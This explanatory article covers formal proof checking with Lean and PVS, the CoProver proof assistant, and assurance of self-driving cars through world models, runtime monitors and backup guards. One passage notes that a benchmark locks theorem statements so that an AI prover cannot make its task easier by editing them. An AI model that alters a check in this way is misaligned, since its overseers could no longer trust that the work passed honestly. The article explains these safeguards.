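Besides set theory, users have to trust the official Lean kernel, which checked the consistency proof, and Lean's compiler, which compiles con-leche and may have bugs. To reduce the risk of compiler bugs, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and proved that the translation follows the same algorithm. When an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November 2026, mathematicians used con-leche to check it.

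None of this helps with a theorem that states the wrong thing. In *The Footprint Moved*, for example, the owner of the personal website Artificial Wasteland reviewed 26 Lean files that the site described as machine-checked. Six kernels accepted all 26, yet thirteen statements on the site's pages claimed more than the files proved. Reservoir's *lean eval*, a benchmark for AI provers, deals with one version of the problem by keeping each theorem's statement in a file that the solver must not edit. This prevents an AI from making its task easier by changing the statement, but a person still has to write the statement correctly.

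### CoProver

Shankar's own work on AI provers began with *CoProver* (Yeh, Hitaj and colleagues, 2023), a system that helps people use PVS. He and Owre were part of the group at SRI that built it. At each point in a proof, a PVS user chooses among more than a hundred commands, and may also need a lemma (a theorem proved earlier) from a library of thousands. CoProver suggests commands and lemmas using a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models.

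The team trained CoProver on PVSLib, NASA's library of PVS proofs, which contains 184,335 proof steps. For command prediction, they used 90 per cent of a sample of 20,000 steps for training and the rest for testing. The input was the current state of the proof and the last three commands. CoProver's first suggestion matched the human expert's choice 48 per cent of the time, and its top seven included that choice over 70 per cent of the time. As baselines, the team trained older classifiers on weighted counts of the symbols in the proof state, and these reached at most 30 per cent. A fairer comparison is with classifiers that could also use short sequences of symbols, the best of which reached 37 per cent.

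For lemmas, the team used 20,221 proof steps in which a person had used one, with 12,132 for training and 8,089 for testing. CoProver had to rank 9,468 candidates. It was scored by mean reciprocal rank, which gives 1 point if the right lemma comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, 1/3 if it comes third and so on, then averages the results. CoProver scored 0.51 and the best baseline 0.043. The paper's interpretation of 0.51, that the right lemma typically appears around second place, does not follow, because a system that put the right lemma first half the time and thousandth the other half would also score about 0.5.

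The scores may also overstate CoProver's ability because the team split the steps at random, so steps from the same proof could land in both the training and the test data. On the other hand, the test counted only the expert's choice as correct, even where another would have worked. One user at SRI was surprised when CoProver suggested an automated command in a proof about convergence, and the command finished the proof. The team thought the model had probably learned complex structural cues, not deep reasoning. They planned a large user study, but had only the favourable impressions of SRI's own developers to report.

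CoProver left the proof to the user. Three years later, Claude wrote con-leche and its consistency proof under an expert's direction. In the same month, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by its models, about 45 per cent of them with some Lean code, according to the Xena Project's post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The post warns that readers need to run several tests before relying on AI-generated Lean code, and that nobody had yet run them systematically on these papers.

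### Beyond QED

In his talk "Beyond QED" on 10 April 2026, Shankar argued that completing a proof is no longer enough. He wants formal proofs to be beautiful, meaning that they capture the crux of an argument in a general way, with simple, direct steps and little that is irrelevant or surprising. People can then learn from these proofs and reuse them.

Shankar gave Edsger Dijkstra's proof of the pigeonhole principle as an example of one that loses its beauty when formalised. If N + 1 pigeons occupy N holes, the fullest hole holds at least the average number, (N + 1)/N, which is more than 1, so at least two pigeons share a hole. A formal version needs definitions of counting, maximum and average, all more complicated than the fact being proved, which is only that the pigeons cannot each have their own hole.

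Shankar sees uses for AI in all four phases of work on a proof. During exploration, it can turn a loose informal argument into precise definitions and statements. The difference between a valid proof and a proof of the intended theorem matters most here, because a mistranslation can pass every later check. During development, systems like CoProver can suggest steps, find lemmas and diagnose failures. For presentation, AI can tidy a proof and explain it in prose, and for maintenance it can reorganise proofs and extract parts for a library.

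He tested its ability to explain using a program of his own. The N-queens problem is to place N queens on an N × N chessboard so that none attacks another. On a 4 × 4 board, placing queens in columns 2, 4, 1 and 3 of successive rows is a solution, while a 3 × 3 board has none. Shankar wrote and verified a search program in PVS in less than an hour, and most of the proof is in the program's types. The result type allows the program to return a board only if it is a solution, and to report failure only if no solution exists.

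The search function tries the columns of a row in turn. Its type requires that no column already tried can lead to a solution, so when the columns run out, failure is the correct answer for that row. Another of its arguments is the function that searches the remaining rows, whose type guarantees that its reports of failure are correct too. PVS generated 21 proof obligations from these types, and Shankar had to prove only five of them interactively, in five to ten steps each.

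Shankar asked Claude how the program solved the problem, and Claude described the procedure step by step. He found this "impressive" but "quite hand-wavy", because it missed the significance of the result type and of the function passed to the search. Those two parts explain why the program is right when it reports that no solution exists. This was a single exchange with a version of Claude that he did not name, so it is weak evidence about what models can do now. It does illustrate that he wants an explanation to cover why a program works as well as what it does.

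The N-queens theorem also doesn't cover speed. The program on Shankar's slides tests only complete boards, so on a 3 × 3 board it tries all 27 arrangements with one queen per row before ending without a solution. On large boards the same method could take impractically long, and the proof would still be valid.

Shankar warned that leaving problem solving and proof entirely to AI might save labour, but risks creating technical debt, eroding people's skills, widening inequality and "drowning the world with AI slop". Technical debt is the future work people create by accepting something hard to maintain, and there is some evidence for this concern. In *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part*, Ilin and Nugent (2026) distinguish between closing the gaps in a formal proof, which language models can often do, and producing a formalisation that others can build on. When the Lean team revises its official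 kernel, Breitner has to patch con-leche's proof to match. The talk offers no data on lost skills or inequality. Shankar proposes instead using AI to help novices learn quickly and to let experts take on harder problems.

He ended with open questions, including whether AI models will amplify human intelligence or replace it, and whether they "will even need proof assistants for ground truth". Models still make mistakes without one. OpenAI has retracted three of its 722 papers because of a sign error, and none of the three came with Lean code. If models stopped making such mistakes, they might no longer need a proof assistant to get mathematics right, but people would still need grounds for believing them. Lean provides only some of those grounds. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman writes that he believes results verified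 in Lean, but that this is "basically an appeal to authority" until he has studied the proof and convinced himself.

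## Assuring autonomous systems that perceive through machine learning

A proof about a self-driving car's software cannot establish that the car has detected a pedestrian. In the eight variables model, detection falls under SensorAccuracy, the premise that is especially hard to support when a system uses learned components. Jha, Rushby and Shankar (2020) proposed a design meant to make this premise easier to support, and outlined an assurance case for it, in *Model-Centered Assurance For Autonomous Systems*. They call the paper "purely conceptual" and offer neither mathematics nor a case study. A few months later, in a talk on the same joint work, *Model-Centered Assurance for Safe Autonomy*, Rushby (2021) described his focus as "theory/speculation".

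### Checking actions against a world model

The three authors divide an autonomous system into perception, which builds a world model, and action, which uses that model to plan what the system does next. The world model is the system's internal representation of its surroundings. For a car, it includes the road layout, the traffic signals, and the position, speed, type and likely intentions of nearby vehicles and pedestrians.

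Planning may require AI, but checking a plan is easier. Suppose the car's planner proposes to overtake a cyclist. A monitor, a simpler program that can override planned actions, can calculate whether the car might hit the cyclist, whatever the cyclist does. Engineers can write the monitor as ordinary software and assure it by established methods. But the monitor takes the cyclist's position from the world model, so if the cyclist is missing from that model, even a correct monitor will allow a plan that hits the cyclist.

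A monitor could instead have its own simple sensing, like the emergency braking in many ordinary cars. Jha and colleagues endorse such monitors as last-second protection and for detecting that a car has left the conditions it was designed for, but consider them too crude for overall safety. For example, if a car moves over to give a cyclist more room, a lane-keeping monitor might steer it back towards the cyclist. If a monitor could perceive the road well without machine learning, it would be unclear why the car needs machine learning at all, and a monitor that uses machine learning brings back the original problem. Jha and colleagues therefore prefer a monitor that shares the planner's world model, or builds a second one from much the same sensors, and concentrate on assuring the model.

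The model can be imperfect as long as it is safely approximate, meaning that the set of actions that are safe according to the model, S(M), is a subset of those that are safe in the world, S(W). Overestimating a parked van's width by half a metre may rule out a gap the car could have used, but it won't make a collision count as safe, whereas omitting a pedestrian might. A model in which no action is safe also meets the definition, so a usable model must also allow some actions.

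### Fragile classifications and the Uber crash

The software that detects objects in camera images is usually a neural network trained on a vast number of labelled pictures. Researchers have found that changes too small for a person to notice can make such a network give a completely different answer, and that small stickers can make it misread a traffic sign. Many treat these "adversarial examples" as attacks to defend against. Jha and colleagues think they reveal a more general weakness, in which every correctly classified image may be a few pixel changes away from several misclassified ones. They believe the networks only fit curves to patterns of pixels and that it is "reckless" to assume their impressive performance is robust.

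They also say that such networks will always fail more often than a safety-critical system can tolerate. Adversarial examples alone do not establish that, because people find them by searching for the small changes to an image that cause the worst errors. That search does not measure how often a camera on a real road will produce such an image.

Proofs about neural networks provide only limited assurance. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024, last revised in June 2025), Rushby and Robin Bloomfield, an assurance specialist at City, University of London, point out that techniques for guaranteeing robustness have scaled only to relatively simple systems, not to the object detector of a self-driving car. They add that robustness is not the property people need most, because a robust network can give the same wrong answer for every small variation of an image.

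The 2020 paper's main example of a bad world model is a fatal crash in Arizona on 18 March 2018, when an Uber self-driving car hit a woman who was walking a bicycle across the road. The car had cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Its software classified her as follows:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Sensor |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Radar |
| 5.2 | Other | Lidar |
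| 4.2 | Vehicle | Lidar |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Lidar |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Lidar |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Lidar |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Lidar |

Each time the label changed, the software stopped using the woman's earlier positions to predict her path. It therefore never identified her as crossing the road, although the sensors had detected her for several seconds. Jha and colleagues conclude that a system should not readily let one new reading overturn a model built from much more information.

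The crash is good evidence against discarding an object's history, but weaker evidence for Bloomfield and Rushby's design, since a conventional tracker that kept the history when the object's label changed would also have avoided this fault. They acknowledge that the car combined its sensor data unusually badly and that newer cars do it better, but they say nobody knows how to assure the better methods.

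### How much road testing would be enough

Jha and colleagues reject road testing as a substitute for a better design. They cite estimates from studies, including one by the research organisation RAND, that such testing would require hundreds of millions to tens of billions of miles of driving.

Bloomfield and Rushby put the rate of fatal accidents in the United States at a little over 10 per billion miles. At exactly 10 per billion, the chance of driving n miles without a fatal accident is e^(−n/100,000,000), which falls to 5 per cent at about 300 million miles. Driving that far without a fatal accident would therefore be good evidence that a self-driving car is at least as safe as a human driver. Because the public may be less forgiving of machines, they suggest that self-driving cars should perhaps be 100 or even 1,000 times safer than human drivers. Showing a hundredfold improvement this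 way would take 30 billion miles.

Whether testing is feasible therefore depends on the claim. Ten thousand cars that each drive 30,000 miles a year would cover 300 million miles in one year. Comparing injuries takes fewer miles than comparing deaths, because injuries are more common. But those cars would be on public roads before the evidence existed. New software or unfamiliar streets could also make the earlier miles less relevant.

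Evidence about the design can reduce the amount of testing needed. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, if engineers know nothing else about a system, n hours without a failure give only about even odds of another n failure-free hours. If they are already 95 per cent confident that it has no faults, the same n hours support a prediction of about 10n more. In the slides for a later talk, *Model-Centered Assurance For Autonomous Systems* (2022), Jha, Rushby and Shankar propose to get this prior confidence from their assurance argument.

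### Predicting what the sensors will report

Perception software usually infers from an image which objects caused it. This is difficult because different scenes can produce the same image. In the proposed design, the world model instead predicts each sensor's next reading, and the software measures the difference between the predicted and actual readings. This approach is called predictive processing, after a theory of how the human brain perceives.

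A small prediction error leads to a small correction. If the model predicts a car 20 metres ahead and the radar puts it at 21, the software might move its estimate to 20.2 metres. The size of the correction depends on the assumed accuracy of the model and the sensor. The Kalman filter, a standard method in control engineering, does this for quantities such as position and speed, and Jha and colleagues want to extend the idea to an object's type and intentions. The software also uses the predictions to direct its search, for example for a lane marking that has partly worn away.

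Prediction errors can also show what an object is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software cannot determine whether an object is a cyclist riding with the traffic at 4 metres per second or a pedestrian crossing at 1.4. Half a second later, the cyclist would be 2 metres further along the road, and the pedestrian 0.7 metres further across it. If the sensors find the object 0.7 metres further across the road, the pedestrian hypothesis has no error and the cyclist hypothesis is wrong by about 2.1 metres. The software can compare the two hypotheses without first choosing a label, which the Uber car's tracker could not do.

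The authors call a large prediction error a surprise. It triggers a slower process, Level 2, which uses explicit knowledge and reasoning to choose among three kinds of response:

- **Adjust the sensors.** If reflections confuse the radar, the system can ignore it for a moment. If fog hides the lane markings, it can infer the lanes from the movements of other cars.
- **Adjust the model.** If many sensors disagree with the model, the world has probably changed in an unexpected way, and the system must revise the model or even rebuild it.
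- **Adjust the world.** If the sun dazzles the cameras, the car can move into the shade of a truck.

Level 2 is also meant to prevent surprises. If a truck blocks the view, Level 2 can add a "ghost" to the model, a hypothetical vehicle behind the truck, so that the planner avoids any manoeuvre that would be dangerous if the vehicle were real.

The main example of Level 2 reasoning is a van with a bicycle painted on its back. From a distance, the camera software correctly labels it a van. As the car gets closer, the software resolves the picture and reports a bicycle, which is a surprise because the model had predicted a van. Level 2 uses the facts that the car is on a freeway and that bicycles are banned there to infer that the object is still a van.

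### The argument, fault by fault

To show that the model stays safely approximate, the authors consider what could go wrong and how the system would respond.

| Fault | Example | Response | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic perception fault | The software never detects red cars | Developers find and remove it before release | Simulation tests would reveal it |
| Local perception fault | The software misreads a few camera frames | The system extrapolates from the model or uses other sensors | The world changes gradually, or different sensors fail independently |
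| Hardware fault | A camera stops working | The underlying computer platform handles it | The platform tolerates such faults |
| Wrong model or unexpected event | A pedestrian steps into the road | Level 2 repairs the model or changes the car's behaviour | The repaired model is safely approximate |

Surprise cannot detect every fault. For example, a system that never detects red cars builds a model without them and predicts that its sensors will report none. This prediction matches the sensor reports, so the prediction error is zero until the vehicle hits a red car.

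The authors propose looking for such faults in simulation. Developers generate an artificial world, feed images of it to the perception software and compare the resulting model with the original. The authors suggest that a few million simulated miles, some with rain or fog, could give reasonable assurance. This is far less than the road-testing figures because the tests are meant to find faults that affect many situations and last for some time, rather than rare accidents. But the authors don't derive the number, and the method works only if the simulated world contains the relevant objects and they look enough like real ones. They also suggest corrupting sensor interpretations in simulation to check that surprises occur when they should.

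The assumption that sensors fail independently is also open to doubt. Jha and colleagues find it plausible, especially for sensors that rely on different physical effects. Bloomfield and Rushby see no feasible way to confirm it and no strong reason to believe it, because some situations are hard for every sensor to interpret. In San Francisco, for example, a car with a human driver threw a pedestrian under a self-driving taxi, which dragged the victim for several yards. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that any test set would have included such an event.

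The argument also has a gap at Level 2. The authors say that its reasoning can only make the model safer because it makes the model more cautious. This is true of a ghost vehicle, which takes options away from the planner, but they make the same claim about the painted van, where Level 2 dismisses a bicycle that a sensor has reported. If a cyclist really were on the freeway, the model would contain a van where there was a slow, unprotected person. Following at normal speed could then be fatal even though it was safe according to the model, so the model would not be safely approximate. The authors set aside exceptions to the ban on bicycles and do not raise this difficulty, but it follows from their own definition.

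The system could keep both possibilities in the model and allow only actions that are safe for both. The car might then brake for every picture of a bicycle, and sudden braking on a freeway is itself dangerous. The 2022 slides say only that Level 2 "typically" increases uncertainty, which is easier to defend, but they still use the same example.

### Experiments at SRI

According to the 2022 slides, the approach needs experimental validation and Jha's group now has some. Roy, Cobb and colleagues built a two-layer monitor that follows the 2020 proposal, and describe it in *Runtime Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks Using Top-Down Context Models*. Jha is a co-author, while Rushby and Shankar are only thanked for discussions in the acknowledgements.

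The first layer checks whether an image resembles the training data. When the team set it to accept 95 per cent of familiar images, it rejected between 84 and 98 per cent of unfamiliar ones. It beat three existing methods in three of five comparisons. The second layer checks whether an object fits its surroundings. The team made 106,060 images with objects in unusual places and measured how often the layer gave an out-of-place object a higher surprise score than an ordinary one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The layer scored 0.980, while a version that ignored the labels, sizes and positions of neighbouring objects scored 0.589.

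The same experiment is relevant to the painted van. With context, the system correctly identified 98 per cent of ordinary objects but only 30 per cent of out-of-place ones. Without context, it identified 77 and 69 per cent. Context was very useful for detecting that something was odd, but it made the system much worse at recognising what the odd object was. This is a reason to use context to flag odd objects and to be wary of letting it override a sensor's reading.

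Jha's group developed the approach further in TrinityAI, a neurosymbolic system, which combines neural networks with explicit logical reasoning. SRI names Jha as principal investigator of the DARPA-funded project, which has partners at Carnegie Mellon, the University of California at Los Angeles and the US Military Academy. *Building Trustworthy, Resilient and Interpretable AI*, a set of slides by Jha from 2022, reports how accurately the system classified partly hidden objects in nuScenes, a collection of street scenes from Boston and Singapore.

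| Share of object hidden | Ordinary network, all objects | TrinityAI, all objects | Ordinary network, bicycles | TrinityAI, bicycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.65% | 95.51% | 57.24% | 66.25% |
| 30% | 83.24% | 94.70% | 12.52% | 66.66% |
| 50% | 79.17% | 93.13% | 2.36% | 31.36% |

Context helps, but bicycles make up only about 1 per cent of the objects, so the system's poor performance on them barely affects the overall score. TrinityAI still misclassified more than two-thirds of the half-hidden bicycles. The scores are also for single objects, so they do not measure how often a car would act on a dangerous model.

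Three years later, Jha, in *Towards Scalable, Trustworthy, and Collaborative AI*, named weak quantitative reasoning as a key limitation of the approach. The same slides describe a monitor that checks driving rules written in formal logic. One rule requires the monitored car to begin braking if it is going faster than 25 miles per hour and another car is within 25 metres. The rule is exact, but the monitor relies on a vision-language model, which handles both images and text, to locate the other car. Off-the-shelf models had limited ability to do this, though further training improved them significantly. As of October 2026, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) still lists scalable assurance across neural, symbolic and physical parts as an open research problem.

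### Bloomfield and Rushby's backup guard

Bloomfield and Rushby keep much of the 2020 design, including the split between perception and action, predictive processing and the two levels, but they no longer base the main safety claim on it. They expect assurance for its learned components to be weak, which they take to mean a failure rate of roughly one in a thousand. The required rate for fatal accidents in aircraft and cars is one in a billion.

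The main safety claim now depends on a backup guard, a conventionally engineered monitor that uses no machine learning, even for perception. The 2020 paper had endorsed such monitors only for limited purposes. The learned perception and its monitor are still needed to keep emergency interventions tolerably rare. Suppose the planner classifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The backup guard would detect only an obstruction and brake hard. A second safety system with its own perception could have changed lanes earlier, making the guard's intervention unnecessary. Nuclear power stations use a similar arrangement, in which a limitation system is meant to keep the reactor within safe bounds so that the shutdown system doesn't have to intervene.

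A backup guard is enough for some machines, such as a drone that is safe as long as it stays inside a certain area. Conventional navigation equipment can check the drone's position and take over when it reaches the boundary. City driving is much harder. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which current emergency braking systems gave some protection against running into the car in front, but none against hitting a car crossing at a junction. They propose a set of guards, each specialised for a narrow range of conditions, with an assured detector to choose between them. They recommend that researchers build and test such systems, so guards for city driving are also still a proposal.

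They apply the same approach to AI in general. If a trusted conventional tool can check a plan or program that an AI system produces, they do not mind how the system produced it. For artificial general intelligence, they think guards would again depend on a sound world model. People would state the safety requirements in human terms, but the AI might represent the world in quite different terms, and they consider aligning the two a substantial challenge.

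These views on general AI are Bloomfield and Rushby's, and Shankar did not co-write their report. He did co-write the 2020 paper, whose warning about neural networks concerns whether a machine perceives its surroundings correctly. That paper does not discuss whether an AI system's goals match its users' goals.
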